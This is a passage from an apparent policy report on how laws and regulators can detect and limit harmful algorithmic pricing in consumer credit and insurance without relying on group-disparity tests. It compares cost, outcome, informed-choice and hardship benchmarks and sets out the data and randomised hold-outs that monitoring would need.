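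The simulation measures harm as a gap between groups, so it doesn't test exploitation that falls equally on all of them. The lender that approves 60% of each group and leaves a quarter of those borrowers worse off has a gap of zero, so the right-hand side of the unfairness formula can't be positive. An alternative that refused all the harmful loans would fail if it were even slightly less accurate, whatever the value of *c*. The legal test isn't limited to gaps between groups, since "substantial injury" can mean the money that borrowers lose.

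### When a firm takes unreasonable advantage

The Dodd-Frank ban on abusive conduct fits the exploitation of customers' mistakes better, because it covers taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding. The statute doesn't require proof of substantial injury or a weighing of the harm against benefits to others.

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's example, a bank raises its overdraft fee from a flat $0.80 per dollar to $2 for customers it knows overdraw by mistake. These customers don't expect to pay the fee, so they lack understanding of what the account will cost. The bank raised the fee because of that misunderstanding, which makes its advantage look unreasonable. The flat $0.80 fee is harder to challenge, although it also costs these customers money.

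The statute doesn't mention intent either, but it is unclear how a court would treat a bank that merely let a model choose the fee. The bank might say it knew only that some customers were profitable, not why. A regulator could reply that the fee records made the reason obvious. In 2023 the CFPB issued a policy statement explaining how it would interpret abusiveness, but it withdrew the statement in 2025, so lenders have little official guidance. Credit Acceptance settled the claim that its loans were abusive before a court could decide it.

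Deception law may be easier to use when the problem is how a firm presents its terms. It applies when a firm misled consumers, or was likely to, about something that mattered to their decision, and the consumers interpreted the firm's message reasonably. A card issuer that advertises a low introductory rate on the envelope and describes the late fee pages later might argue that it disclosed everything. Gillis and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which a court rejected that kind of defence from the fuel card company FleetCor, because its tiny print didn't correct the overall impression its adverts gave.

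Federal enforcement has weakened here too. Early in 2025 the CFPB told its staff to stop investigative work. State attorneys general can enforce the Dodd-Frank ban themselves, and every state has its own law against unfair or deceptive practices. But by one count that Gillis and colleagues cite, seven states exempt most lenders from these laws and 21 exempt insurers. Few states forbid abusive conduct as such, though a law signed in December 2025 lets New York's attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices.

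Federal law protects insurance customers less than borrowers. Dodd-Frank largely leaves the business of insurance to the states, so its ban on abusive practices is unlikely to reach an insurer that charges loyal customers more.

### Can the borrower afford it?

Affordability rules address the weakness of default models more directly. The UK's FCA requires lenders to assess the risk that the borrower won't repay separately from the risk that repaying will hurt her. Lenders must consider whether she can make the payments without borrowing more, missing other payments she is obliged to make, or significantly harming her finances.

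Under the FCA's rule, the lender should have tried to foresee the rent arrears that Carol ran up to repay her payday loan. It can't skip this check simply because she is likely to repay. It doesn't have to predict every misfortune, though, and how thorough the check must be depends on the size and cost of the loan.

Repeat borrowing matters for the same reason. In 2020 the High Court found that Elevate Credit, which lent online under the name Sunny, had broken the affordability rules by failing to properly consider customers' history of repeat loans. The UK extended regulation to buy-now-pay-later loans from third-party lenders in July 2026, and affordability checks now apply to those loans too.

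The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws that each member state has to pass. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many small, short-term and interest-free loans that the previous directive left out. The lender must assess creditworthiness in the borrower's interest, using information about her income and expenses, and may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations under the contract. A separate directive imposes a similar duty on mortgage lenders.

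The EU wording is less explicit than the British about what a borrower may have to sacrifice. A lender could argue that Carol was likely to meet her obligations, and she did meet them. The requirement to act in her interest and prevent over-indebtedness counts against that argument. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice read the previous directive strictly, holding that a country could penalise a lender for skipping the creditworthiness check even though the borrower had repaid in full and suffered no harm.

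Affordability duties can also lead lenders to turn away people who would have gained from a loan. Many of the rejected South African applicants did better with a loan, and a cautious check of their budgets might have excluded them. The rules do little to protect a borrower who can easily afford a loan but pays too much because she never looked for a cheaper one.

### A duty to deliver good outcomes

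The UK's Consumer Duty covers more of these cases. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price and value, consumer understanding, and customer support. The FCA has applied the duty to products still on sale since July 2023 and to older, closed products since July 2024.

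The price rule requires a reasonable relationship between the price customers pay and the benefit they get. Erin willingly paid £95 for a product worth only £60 to her, but her willingness is no defence, because the rule compares the price with the benefit. In its guidance on good faith, the FCA also tells firms not to exploit customers' behavioural biases or take advantage of their vulnerability. A lender that used time of day to find customers who overestimate the value of its product could therefore breach the Duty, even if those customers were evenly spread across races and sexes.

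The product is worth £100 to Farid, so £95 is a tolerable price for him, but the firm may be unable to tell him from Erin. The Duty requires a firm to consider the groups of customers a product is meant for, and whether some of them, including vulnerable ones, get poor value. It doesn't require the firm to work out fair value for every individual. If the firm's groups are too broad, the average hides Erin's loss, much as it does in a disparity test.

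The Duty also leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't set a maximum margin, and firms may charge different customers different prices. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service but can't sue for breach of the Duty itself, so its effect depends heavily on the FCA. For home and motor insurance, the FCA made a more specific rule that bans firms from charging renewing customers more than new ones.

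### The same premium for the same risk

American insurance law offers a simpler way to challenge demand-based pricing. State laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is unfairly discriminatory if the insurer charges different prices to people who pose the same risk and cost the same to serve, even if those people do not differ in race, sex or any other protected trait.

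In 2014 Maryland's insurance regulator was the first to declare that this standard forbids price optimisation, the industry's name for setting premiums partly by how customers will react to them. More than a dozen other states followed, including California, Florida and Ohio. California's definition covers any method that considers whether a person or group is willing to pay more than others.

This fits price walking closely. The two customers who cost the same to cover pay £350 and £500 because one is readier to leave. That difference breaks the rule, and the regulator doesn't have to show that the customer paying £500 was confused, poor or a member of a protected class. Maryland rejected Allstate's plan on the same principle.

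Enforcing the rule is harder, because a regulator must know each customer's expected cost to tell whether the price departs from it. An insurer may also present a limit on price changes as protection against sudden increases, as Allstate did, while using it to keep loyal customers' prices too high. The rule also doesn't cover an insurer that overcharges every customer by £100, because that insurer still treats equal risks equally. A regulator would have to challenge the overcharge as an excessive rate, which is a separate test.

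The rule can also forbid price differences that do little harm, such as a discount for a customer who threatens to leave. But other customers pay for these discounts, and judging by the FCA's figures, many of them don't know the discounts exist.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The most direct prohibition is in the EU AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

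A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exploit people, because an effect is enough. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in serious financial difficulty. A lender that used a model to find indebted people and persuade them to take loans like Ben's could plausibly fall under the ban, whatever the borrowers' race or sex.

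The ban is much weaker against overcharging customers who renew out of inertia. Someone who never compares renewal prices may not be old, disabled or poor. The insurer hasn't obviously distorted her behaviour either, since she would have renewed anyway, and a court might not regard an extra £23 a year as significant harm. The ban is more likely to cover card offers aimed at less-educated people, but this is uncertain too. Education may be part of a person's social situation, but the Act doesn't list it, and a slightly higher late fee causes limited harm.

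The Act also classes some systems as high-risk, which subjects them to duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight without banning them. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but not in home or motor insurance. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The ban on exploiting vulnerability was already in force when the Commission made this proposal, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems.

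### Telling customers about a personalised price, or banning it

Most of the recent laws on personalised pricing require disclosure. New York passed one in May 2025, and it took effect that November after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by retailers. A business that uses personal data to set an individual price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". But the law exempts insurers and financial institutions that are subject to federal financial privacy rules, so it leaves out most of the firms that set credit and insurance prices.

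EU law covers personalised offers and prices through disclosure rules. Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, lenders must tell consumers when an offer is personalised through automated processing of their data. A separate directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, requires firms to disclose when automated decision-making has personalised a price.

Such a notice might prompt an insurance customer to compare prices, which would help if her only mistake was to assume that everyone paid the same. It would do less for Erin, who could know that an algorithm set the price and still not realise that the product is worth only £60 to her. It would not help a borrower who can't get a loan elsewhere.

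Outright bans are rarer and narrower. In 2026, Maryland banned large food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge individual shoppers more. The state's insurers have faced a similar limit on personalised pricing since 2014, but the new law doesn't cover lenders.

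## How can harm be judged without comparing groups?

The laws that address exploitation without comparing protected classes still involve comparing the customer's position with a benchmark, such as the cost of covering her risk or the size of her budget. Measuring harm that every group shares requires a benchmark of this kind, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four benchmarks

The cost benchmark compares the price a customer pays, *P*, with the cost of serving someone who poses the same risk, *C*(*r*):

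$$\text{overcharge} = P - C(r)$$

The cost includes expected claims or defaults, running expenses and a normal return on the firm's capital. The FCA's customer margin is a rougher version that subtracts only expected claims.

The outcome benchmark compares how a customer ends up with how she would have ended up otherwise:

$$\text{effect} = U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{alternative}}$$

*U* is her welfare, measured in pounds in the examples below. The alternative can be that she never bought the product, or that the firm charged everyone with her risk the same price. A negative effect means she is worse off.

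The informed-choice benchmark compares what she chose with what she would have chosen if she had understood the terms and known what else was available:

$$\text{loss} = V(\text{informed choice}) - V(\text{actual choice})$$

*V* is the value she would put on each option with that knowledge.

Under the hardship benchmark, a new payment is harmful if it leaves her unable to cover her essentials and existing debts:

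$$\text{income} - \text{essentials} - \text{existing debt payments} - \text{new payments} < 0$$

A lender can check this against a budget before the sale, and can look for arrears or missed essentials afterwards.

### A car repair and an insurance renewal

Grace borrows £500 to repair her car and repays £110 a month for six months, a total of £660, so the lender charges her £160. Each borrower with her level of risk costs the lender £150 to serve, and it charges them all £160. Without the car, she would have lost £800 in take-home pay over the six months. A credit union that collects repayments directly from wages would have lent her the £500 for a year for £40, but she had never heard of it. With the car running, she takes home £1,500 a month and spends £1,420 on essentials. She has no other debts.

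Henry's insurer renews his home policy for £340. Covering him costs the insurer £240. He would pay up to £500 rather than go without insurance. If the insurer had to set one price for everyone with his risk, it would charge £270. Another insurer offers the same cover for £250, but Henry assumes that £340 is the going rate. Switching would take an evening, which he values at £40. After all his bills, he has £900 left each month.

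| Benchmark | Grace's loan | Henry's renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £10 too much | £100 too much |
| Outcome, compared with no product | £140 better off | £160 better off |
| Outcome, compared with a uniform price | No difference | £70 worse off |
| Informed choice | £120 worse off | £50 worse off |
| Hardship | £30 a month short | None |

Henry is harmed much more than Grace under the cost benchmark, but only Grace is harmed under the hardship benchmark. Both are better off than they would have been with no product, but that standard is easy to meet, since Henry's insurer could charge him £499 and still meet it.

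Grace's lender does well on the cost benchmark partly because its own costs are high. The credit union has fewer defaults to cover because it collects from wages, so it can charge much less. A regulator could use an efficient lender's costs as the benchmark instead, but would then have to decide which lenders could realistically match those costs.

Grace's monthly shortfall doesn't mean the lender should have refused her. Without the car, her income would have been about £133 a month lower, and she would have been £53 short instead of £30. With the credit union's repayments of £45 a month, she would have had £35 to spare. The hardship benchmark correctly identifies her strained budget, but the best remedy here is a different loan.

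Small changes to the facts can reverse a result. If Henry valued his evening at £100, he would stay with his insurer even if he knew about the cheaper policy, so his informed-choice loss would be zero, although the insurer would still be charging him £100 more than cost. If Grace's repair had a one-in-four chance of failing, the loan would save her £600 in pay on average and cost her £660, an expected loss of £60. It makes sense to use the chances known at the time of the sale, because otherwise the lender would be judged partly on luck.

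### What choices reveal

The informed-choice benchmark departs from the theory of revealed preference, which economists have long relied on. If someone picks one option when another is available, economists using this theory infer that she prefers it and count it as better for her. They would conclude from Henry's renewal that he would rather pay £340 than switch, so there is no loss to measure.

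The theory runs into trouble when people choose inconsistently. Suppose Henry renews when a letter tells him that his policy will continue automatically, but switches when a website shows him both prices side by side. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare in such cases without guessing at a person's hidden preferences. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the default or the order of a list, which may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how an outside adviser values the options. One option then counts as better than another only if the choices agree:

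$$x\,P^*\,y \iff \text{the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

This relation never ranks options in a cycle, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that it ranks more pairs of options than any other rule that never contradicts a choice. But Henry sometimes stays and sometimes switches, so the relation ranks neither option above the other at his renewal.

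To reach a verdict, a regulator has to exclude one of Henry's choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misread the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in front of a car doesn't show that they want to be hit. On this view, a choice is a mistake if people misunderstand their options when they make it and choose differently when they understand them. Henry's renewal qualifies because he wrongly believed that other insurers charged about the same. A short quiz about renewal prices could provide evidence of this kind of misunderstanding.

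### Which choices are mistakes?

This definition doesn't cover every choice that people regret. A borrower may plan in January to repay in February, then roll the loan over when February comes, even though she understood the terms both times. One could trust the January plan because she wasn't yet tempted, or the February decision because she didn't feel how badly she needed the money until then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices can't settle which one to trust. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer may also depend on when she is asked.

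In their work on payday loans, Allcott and colleagues measured welfare by borrowers' long-run preferences, which in effect favours the January plan. Their finding that limits on repeat borrowing might help borrowers depends partly on that judgement.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to any attempt to work out what people would have chosen without their psychological quirks. They describe an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $3.12 when choosing between it and money, but wanted $7.12 to sell it if they already had it. The difference seems irrational, but nothing shows which price is the mistake. They argue that saying one of the prices reflects a student's true preference means imagining a perfectly rational person trapped inside the real one.

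*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This doesn't require an inner rational agent. But a student could meet this requirement by settling on either price.

Infante and colleagues concede that some mistakes are clear. In energy markets, customers often fail to buy from the cheapest supplier even though the product is identical, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Henry's renewal is close to this case, because the cover is the same. Grace's choice of loan is a little harder to judge, because the cheaper loan lasts twice as long and she might dislike being in debt for a year. It is harder still to say what a product is really worth to someone who misjudges her own future habits. Bar-Gill and colleagues describe two weaknesses, missing information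 and behavioural bias, and missing information is usually much easier to prove.

### Personalised prices at ZipRecruiter

The outcome benchmark also has problems, because its result depends on the alternative used for comparison. An experiment at the online recruitment service ZipRecruiter shows how much this can matter. In 2015 the company charged small firms $99 a month to look for job candidates. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, worked with the company to quote each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. They used the results and the firms' registration answers, such as their location and staff benefits, to predict how each firm would react to a price.

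The most profitable uniform price was $327. The most profitable personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. Compared with charging everyone $327, personalised prices would raise revenue per prospective customer by 19% and reduce total consumer surplus by 25%. Although 63% of firms would be offered a lower price, their gains would be outweighed by the losses of the firms willing to pay the most, which tended to be larger firms.

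ZipRecruiter then tested personalised prices on new customers, with a cap of $499, against uniform prices of $99 and $249. Revenue per prospective customer was $41.59 with personalised prices and $37.79 at $249, close to what the model had predicted. Nobody can observe consumer surplus directly, so the surplus figures remain estimates from the model:

| Personalised prices | Uniform price for comparison | Change in total consumer surplus |
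|---|---|---|
| No cap | $327 | −25% |
| Capped at $499 | $327 | −2% |
| Capped at $499 | $249 | −11% |

Every firm would have paid more than the original $99, because the lowest price in the model was $126. Dubé and Misra prefer $327 as the comparison because the company was already reviewing its prices and would probably have raised them anyway. A regulator could reasonably ask what customers would have paid without the pricing model, which might be much less than $327.

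The result also depends on how one adds up gains and losses. A simple total counts every dollar equally, but Dubé and Misra also used averages that give more weight to customers with little surplus. Suppose two customers have surpluses of $10 and $190 under a uniform price, and $20 and $100 under personalised prices. The ordinary average falls from $100 to $60, while the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smaller number, rises from $19 to $33. At ZipRecruiter, the harmonic mean rose by 39% under uncapped personalised prices.

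Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports a similar split in ride-hailing, where personalised prices reduced consumer surplus by 2–3% but left 62.5% of riders better off. Both studies estimate the value of a purchase from what people will pay for it. That is reasonable for a firm hiring staff or a passenger who wants a lift, but less so for a borrower who misunderstands a fee.

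### Is a high margin a harm?

Serving one more customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so even at $99 nearly the whole price was margin. A firm that found a good employee through the site was still better off. The extra revenue may have to pay for software and staff, and there is no single correct way to divide those costs among customers.

The objection has less force in insurance, where expected claims make up most of the cost and insurers already estimate them for each policy. Even there, a high margin is a good reason to examine a price more closely, but it doesn't prove harm. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that when FCA supervisors questioned insurers about margins that rose with tenure, the causes were generally technical errors or legitimate differences.

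### Do early discounts make up for later overcharges?

A customer who overpays this year may have underpaid when she joined. The cost benchmark can allow for this by adding up every year she has been with the firm:

$$\text{total overcharge} = \sum_t (P_t - C_t)$$

The total rises above zero once she has more than repaid her early discount.

If discounts exactly offset overcharges across a whole market, banning price walking would change what individual customers paid but not the average price. Chan and colleagues, economists at the FCA, tested the effect of its 2022 ban. In motor insurance, prices rose by £111.14 for new customers and £22.71 for existing ones, but much of this was inflation. After accounting for other influences on prices, they estimated that the ban had reduced the average motor premium by £6.63. They found no statistically significant effect in home insurance.

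Discounts seem to have offset most, but not all, of the overcharge in motor insurance. The estimated ten-year saving is imprecise, ranging from £163 million to £3.0 billion, and excludes the time customers save when they no longer have to switch just to avoid price walking.

Lower prices could also reflect worse cover. Chan and colleagues found higher cover limits but also higher compulsory excesses, the part of a motor claim that customers must pay themselves, and reached no overall conclusion on quality. Fairer Finance, a consumer group, points out that the number of basic "essentials" policies tripled after the ban, and thinks the FCA should accept some responsibility. High inflation at the time makes it hard to tell whether the ban caused the increase. To use the cost benchmark well, a regulator has to compare the price with the cost of the cover the customer receives.

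### Will limits shut people out?

A firm that can no longer overcharge some customers may raise prices for others or stop serving them. Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues found the opposite effect on access in the UK mortgage market (*Refinancing cross-subsidies in the mortgage market*, 2024). British mortgages usually start at a low rate for a short period, then move to a higher one unless the borrower refinances. In early 2015, 35% of outstanding mortgage debt was on the higher rate.

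In their model, a single rate for the whole mortgage would raise consumer surplus by 4.14%. Poorer households would pay lower rates, and more of them would buy homes. Richer households would pay higher rates but would no longer have to spend time and money on refinancing, so they would gain slightly too. The 4.14% figure assumes that lenders would charge the existing average rate. If they charged more, the gains would shrink.

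*Refinancing Frictions, Mortgage Pricing and Redistribution* finds that in the American market, many policies that get people to refinance more often would also cause lenders to raise mortgage rates and reduce access to credit for many borrowers. Restricting the data firms use can also backfire. When Dubé and Misra simulated limits on which facts ZipRecruiter could use to set prices, some limits left customers with less total surplus than full personalisation did.

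The calculation should therefore include loss of access, but the size of that loss depends on the market and the rule. Losing access also harms only people who would have gained from the product, and some payday borrowers near British lenders' cut-offs would not have.

### Who decides what is good for the customer?

A regulator and a customer may disagree about what a good choice is. Grace might knowingly pay £120 more to be out of debt in six months instead of twelve, and Henry might like the way his insurer handles claims. A regulator who counts their choices as mistakes is imposing her own preferences.

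Experts can also misjudge how often people make mistakes. Before releasing their results, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 people with knowledge of payday lending or behavioural economics to predict them. On average, these experts expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, but borrowers underestimated it by only 4. A ban based on the experts' prediction would have restricted borrowers to prevent a mistake that most of them weren't making.

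Defenders of intervention reply that there is often no neutral option. Infante and colleagues discuss Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's example of a cafeteria director who has to put some food at the front of the counter and knows that customers will eat more of whatever is there. An insurer, likewise, has to decide what happens if a customer doesn't answer the renewal letter. This is a good reply to the claim that automatic renewal simply respects the customer's wishes, but it doesn't show that a regulator would choose a better default.

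Hu and Chen proved that, for any set of decisions by a trained classifier, each person's welfare can be weighted so that a planner maximising the weighted total would make the same decisions. A lender that never considers welfare therefore still acts as if some people's welfare counts for more. The proof assumes that everyone benefits from a positive decision, so it doesn't extend directly to harmful loans.

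The strength of the objection depends on what the regulator does with the benchmark. If the regulator makes Henry's insurer show him a competitor's price, he can still stay with that insurer. If the regulator bans Grace's loan, Grace loses the choice and, on the figures above, ends up £140 worse off. Bernheim and Rangel accept a larger role for paternalism when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. They suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people whose judgement is sound, which at least ties the decision to what somebody wanted.

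### Matching the benchmark to the case

For unaffordable credit, the hardship benchmark is the most practical one to use before a loan is made, because the lender can check a budget but can't observe what would happen to that borrower without the money. The outcome benchmark is better for deciding how strict the check should be, using average results from studies of lenders' cut-offs or from randomised trials. Allcott and colleagues caution that such studies don't show how to weigh one outcome against another. If a loan helps people keep their jobs but puts them behind on their bills, someone has to decide which matters more. The cost benchmark is a poor guide to unaffordable credit, since Grace's loan was only £10 above cost.

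The informed-choice benchmark works well for exploitation of customers' mistakes if there is evidence of what they misunderstood. A lender could get that evidence by explaining a fee plainly to a random half of its applicants. If 50 in 100 take the loan without the explanation and 30 in 100 take it with the explanation, about 20 of the 50 would probably have refused if they had understood the fee. The benchmark works less well for present bias, because a borrower can understand the fee and still put off repaying.

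The cost benchmark, added up over the years a customer stays, fits best for prices based on how likely the customer is to leave. A regulator can apply it without knowing why Henry failed to switch or how much he values his evening. The FCA's estimate that some customers could have saved £1.2 billion instead used the average premium for the same risk as its benchmark. That average is easier to calculate, but if every insurer overcharged every customer by £100, it would rise by £100 too, and only a comparison with cost would reveal the overcharge.

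## What would welfare-based monitoring require?

Welfare-based monitoring is supervision that measures how much better or worse off customers are, whether or not groups differ. A regulator needs detailed records from firms to do this. Without them, it can't compare a customer's premium with the cost of covering her, because only the insurer knows how much it expects her to claim. The regulator also needs some way to tell whether a firm's model caused the harm those records reveal.

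### Why not rely on complaints?

Investigating only the firms that customers complain about would miss a lot of wrongdoing, though it would be cheaper. Kim (2026) explains why in *Incognito Consumer Harm*, which studies wrongdoing that firms design so that most victims won't notice it, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly films inside people's homes or a dating app that keeps photo IDs it promised to delete. People who don't know about the harm don't complain or hire lawyers, so these practices tend to come to light through leaks, hacks and whistleblowers.

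Kim's examples concern personal data, but overcharging can go unnoticed in the same way. A customer can see her price in a renewal letter, but not what it costs the insurer to cover her. A regulator that relies on complaints can also focus on the wrong firm. Suppose one insurer overcharges 1,000 customers through a sudden price rise, which 200 of them notice. Another overcharges 10,000 customers through gradual rises, which only 100 notice. If a quarter of those who notice complain, the regulator receives 50 complaints about the first insurer and 25 about the second, which overcharged ten times as many people.

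Complaints are still useful as leads. When the FCA enforced its ban on price walking, it investigated insurers after repeated reports of higher renewal premiums. But as Chan and colleagues explain, it also required firms to submit prices for customers of different tenures, which could reveal a problem that nobody had reported.

### Who has the data?

Monitoring starts with the model's objective, its target variable (what it predicts) and its inputs. An insurer that predicts renewals to plan call-centre staffing poses little risk to customers, but one that uses the same predictions to set prices needs closer scrutiny. The regulator can then choose a benchmark that suits the likely harm and request the records needed to apply it.

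No single organisation holds all of these records:

| Data | Who holds it | How a regulator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, target variable and inputs | The firm, or the supplier of its model | Demand documents, and require firms to secure access in their contracts with suppliers |
| Prices, fees, add-ons and expected claims | Insurers and brokers | Require regular returns or make a one-off request |
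| Missed payments on other debts | Credit reference agencies | Make a data-sharing agreement |
| What customers pay after they leave | Rival firms | Request data from the whole market |
| Vulnerability | Mostly the customers themselves | Survey a sample and match the answers to their accounts |
| Predicted price sensitivity | The firm | Demand each customer's score from the model |
| Protected class | Mortgage lenders for race; often nobody else | Use existing records, or estimate from names and addresses |

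The regulator needs the legal power to compel firms to supply this data. In the UK, the FCA requires regular pricing returns under a general rule-making power in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which its *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) cites. It can also order a firm it regulates to provide specific information. In the United States, a state regulator can ask for customer-level prices when an insurer files its rates, and Allstate supplied such data in Maryland. These powers may not apply to a software company that sells a pricing model, so the regulator has to make the insurer responsible for producing the records.

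The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) shows how much detail such monitoring involves. For each policy, the FCA asked for the price, expected and actual claims, discounts, add-ons, excesses and tenure, as well as any breach of the ban and the compensation paid. Some policies appeared twice because both an insurer and a broker had reported them, so the FCA had to match birth dates, postcodes and policy dates to find the duplicates.

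The FCA has since reduced its regular reporting requirements. Until 2025, a senior manager at each firm had to confirm every year that the firm was complying with the price-walking ban. The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished this requirement. According to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*, the FCA said it had "more proportionate ways" to hold managers accountable. In April 2026, the FCA also dropped three pricing returns, including two on products closed to new customers.

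The loss may be small, because a manager's signature provides little information about how customers fare, and the two returns on closed products repeated information from the main returns. Under the FCA's rules as of April 2026, firms still had to report core prices, claims-related information, add-ons and fees. But closed products deserve attention, because everyone who holds one is a renewing customer.

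### An insurer that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a regulator monitors Tarn, a fictional home insurer with 100,000 renewing customers. Tarn tells the regulator that its pricing system maximises expected profit, using inputs that include a prediction of how likely each customer is to leave if her price rises. The likely harm is overcharging customers who are unlikely to leave, so the regulator chooses the cost benchmark, which compares each price with the cost of serving that customer.

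Tarn supplies each customer's premium, expected claims and score from the retention model. The regulator adds running costs and a normal return on capital, then sorts customers by their scores:

| Likelihood of leaving if the price rises | Customers | Average cost | Average premium | Average overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40,000 | £250 | £245 | −£5 |
| Medium | 30,000 | £250 | £260 | £10 |
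| Low | 30,000 | £250 | £330 | £80 |

Customers overpay by £2.5 million in total, or £25 each on average, but the amounts vary widely. If overcharges in the bottom row are spread evenly between £40 and £120, about 26% of all Tarn's customers pay at least £50 too much, which is 20% above cost.

The regulator next compares groups. A fifth of Tarn's customers belong to the protected class, and 34% of them have a low likelihood of leaving, compared with 29% of the comparison group. Another fifth of customers, drawn from both groups, are vulnerable. Half of these have a low likelihood of leaving, compared with a quarter of everyone else. In every group, 30% have a medium likelihood. The average overcharges are:

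| Groups compared | Average overcharges | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protected class and comparison group | £28.40 and £24.15 | £4.25 |
| Vulnerable customers and everyone else | £42.00 and £20.75 | £21.25 |
| Low and high likelihood of leaving | £80.00 and −£5.00 | £85.00 |

Tarn easily passes a disparity test on its premiums. They average £278.40 for the protected class and £274.15 for the comparison group. This 1.6% gap is below the 5% threshold in Colorado's draft rule. If premiums have a standard deviation of £100, the standardised mean difference is 0.04, below the Upstart monitor's cut-off of 0.30.

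Tarn doesn't know which of its customers are vulnerable, so the regulator has to estimate the second row from a survey. A sample of 2,000 randomly chosen customers, about 400 of them vulnerable, would be large enough to estimate the gap of roughly £21 with a standard error of about £2. The results could still be misleading if vulnerable people were less likely to respond, especially those who also ignore renewal letters.

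### What would customers have paid otherwise?

The £80 overcharge shows how far prices exceed cost, but some customers will avoid it by switching. To find out how much the pricing model costs people after they have had a chance to respond, the regulator can require a randomised hold-out, a group of customers chosen by lottery to whom the firm does not apply the model.

Suppose Tarn selects 2,000 customers with a low likelihood of leaving. It quotes a random half the usual average of £330, and quotes the other half prices based only on cost, which average £250. Of the 1,000 people quoted the usual prices, 900 renew and 100 switch to insurers that charge them £260, so they pay £323 on average. Of the 1,000 in the hold-out, 960 renew and 40 switch to insurers that also charge £250. The model therefore costs these customers

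$$£323 - £250 = £73$$

a year on average. It also causes 60 more people to switch. If each of them values the time at £38, the average in the FCA's survey of home insurance customers, that adds about £2 per customer. With 1,000 people in each half, the standard error is about £4.50, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

Nobody in this experiment pays more than she would have paid without it, though charging people different prices by lottery may seem unfair. UK insurers were already testing small price changes on their customers to train their retention models, and a regulator could ask for those results before ordering new tests. Random price increases would be much harder to justify, and this measurement doesn't need them.

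Quoting people £330 raises a different ethical problem, because continuing the experiment once the results are clear means knowingly letting them overpay. The regulator should therefore decide in advance when the experiment will end and whether Tarn will owe these people refunds. Tarn forgoes about £72,000 by charging the hold-out less, which is small compared with the £2.5 million that its customers overpay.

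Assigning loans by lottery can do more damage, because someone may get a loan that ruins her financially or be refused one that would have saved her job. Comparing applicants on either side of a lender's existing cut-off is usually a safer way to study unaffordable credit.

A hold-out at one insurer also can't show what would happen if every insurer had to stop. Tarn's rivals keep offering discounts to new customers during the experiment, but they might withdraw those discounts if they could no longer recover the cost from customers who stay.

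### Setting a trigger

The regulator should decide which results will trigger an investigation before it sees any. It might investigate if the average overcharge exceeds 5% of cost, or if more than 5% of customers pay at least 20% above cost. Tarn would be investigated under either rule, because its average overcharge is 10% and 26% of its customers pay at least 20% above cost. These thresholds are conventions, like those for disparity tests, and the regulator would have to defend them.

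Failing the test doesn't prove wrongdoing, because margins can rise with tenure for legitimate reasons. For example, people who choose a policy for reasons other than price are more likely to renew it. If an insurer earns a high margin on everyone who buys that policy, it will earn higher margins on its long-standing customers on average, even though it charges nobody more for staying.

This pattern doesn't break the UK ban, but it may still harm customers if the insurer charges them a high price because they don't compare prices. An insurer can identify these customers in their first year and overcharge them from then on. Comparing new and renewing customers could miss this, but comparing customers by predicted price sensitivity could reveal it.

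The trigger needs both conditions. Tarn could respond to the investigation by charging everyone £275. If nobody left, the differences between groups would disappear and nobody would pay 20% above cost, but customers would still overpay by £2.5 million. The condition on the average overcharge would still be met. If Tarn then cut the price to £255, the average overcharge would fall to 2% of cost. The regulator would repeat the measurements the following year to check that the improvement had lasted.

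### The fullest real trial

The UK's ban on price walking took effect on 1 January 2022. The FCA also required insurers to make automatic renewal easier to cancel, check that their products offer fair value, and report their prices.

Chan and colleagues evaluated these measures in July 2025. They collected policies from 16 home insurance firms and 13 motor insurance firms, which had about 80% and 57% of their markets. The data covered about 10% of each firm's customers from 2019 to early 2024. Average prices changed as follows:

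| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Home, existing minus new | £95.38 | £49.17 |
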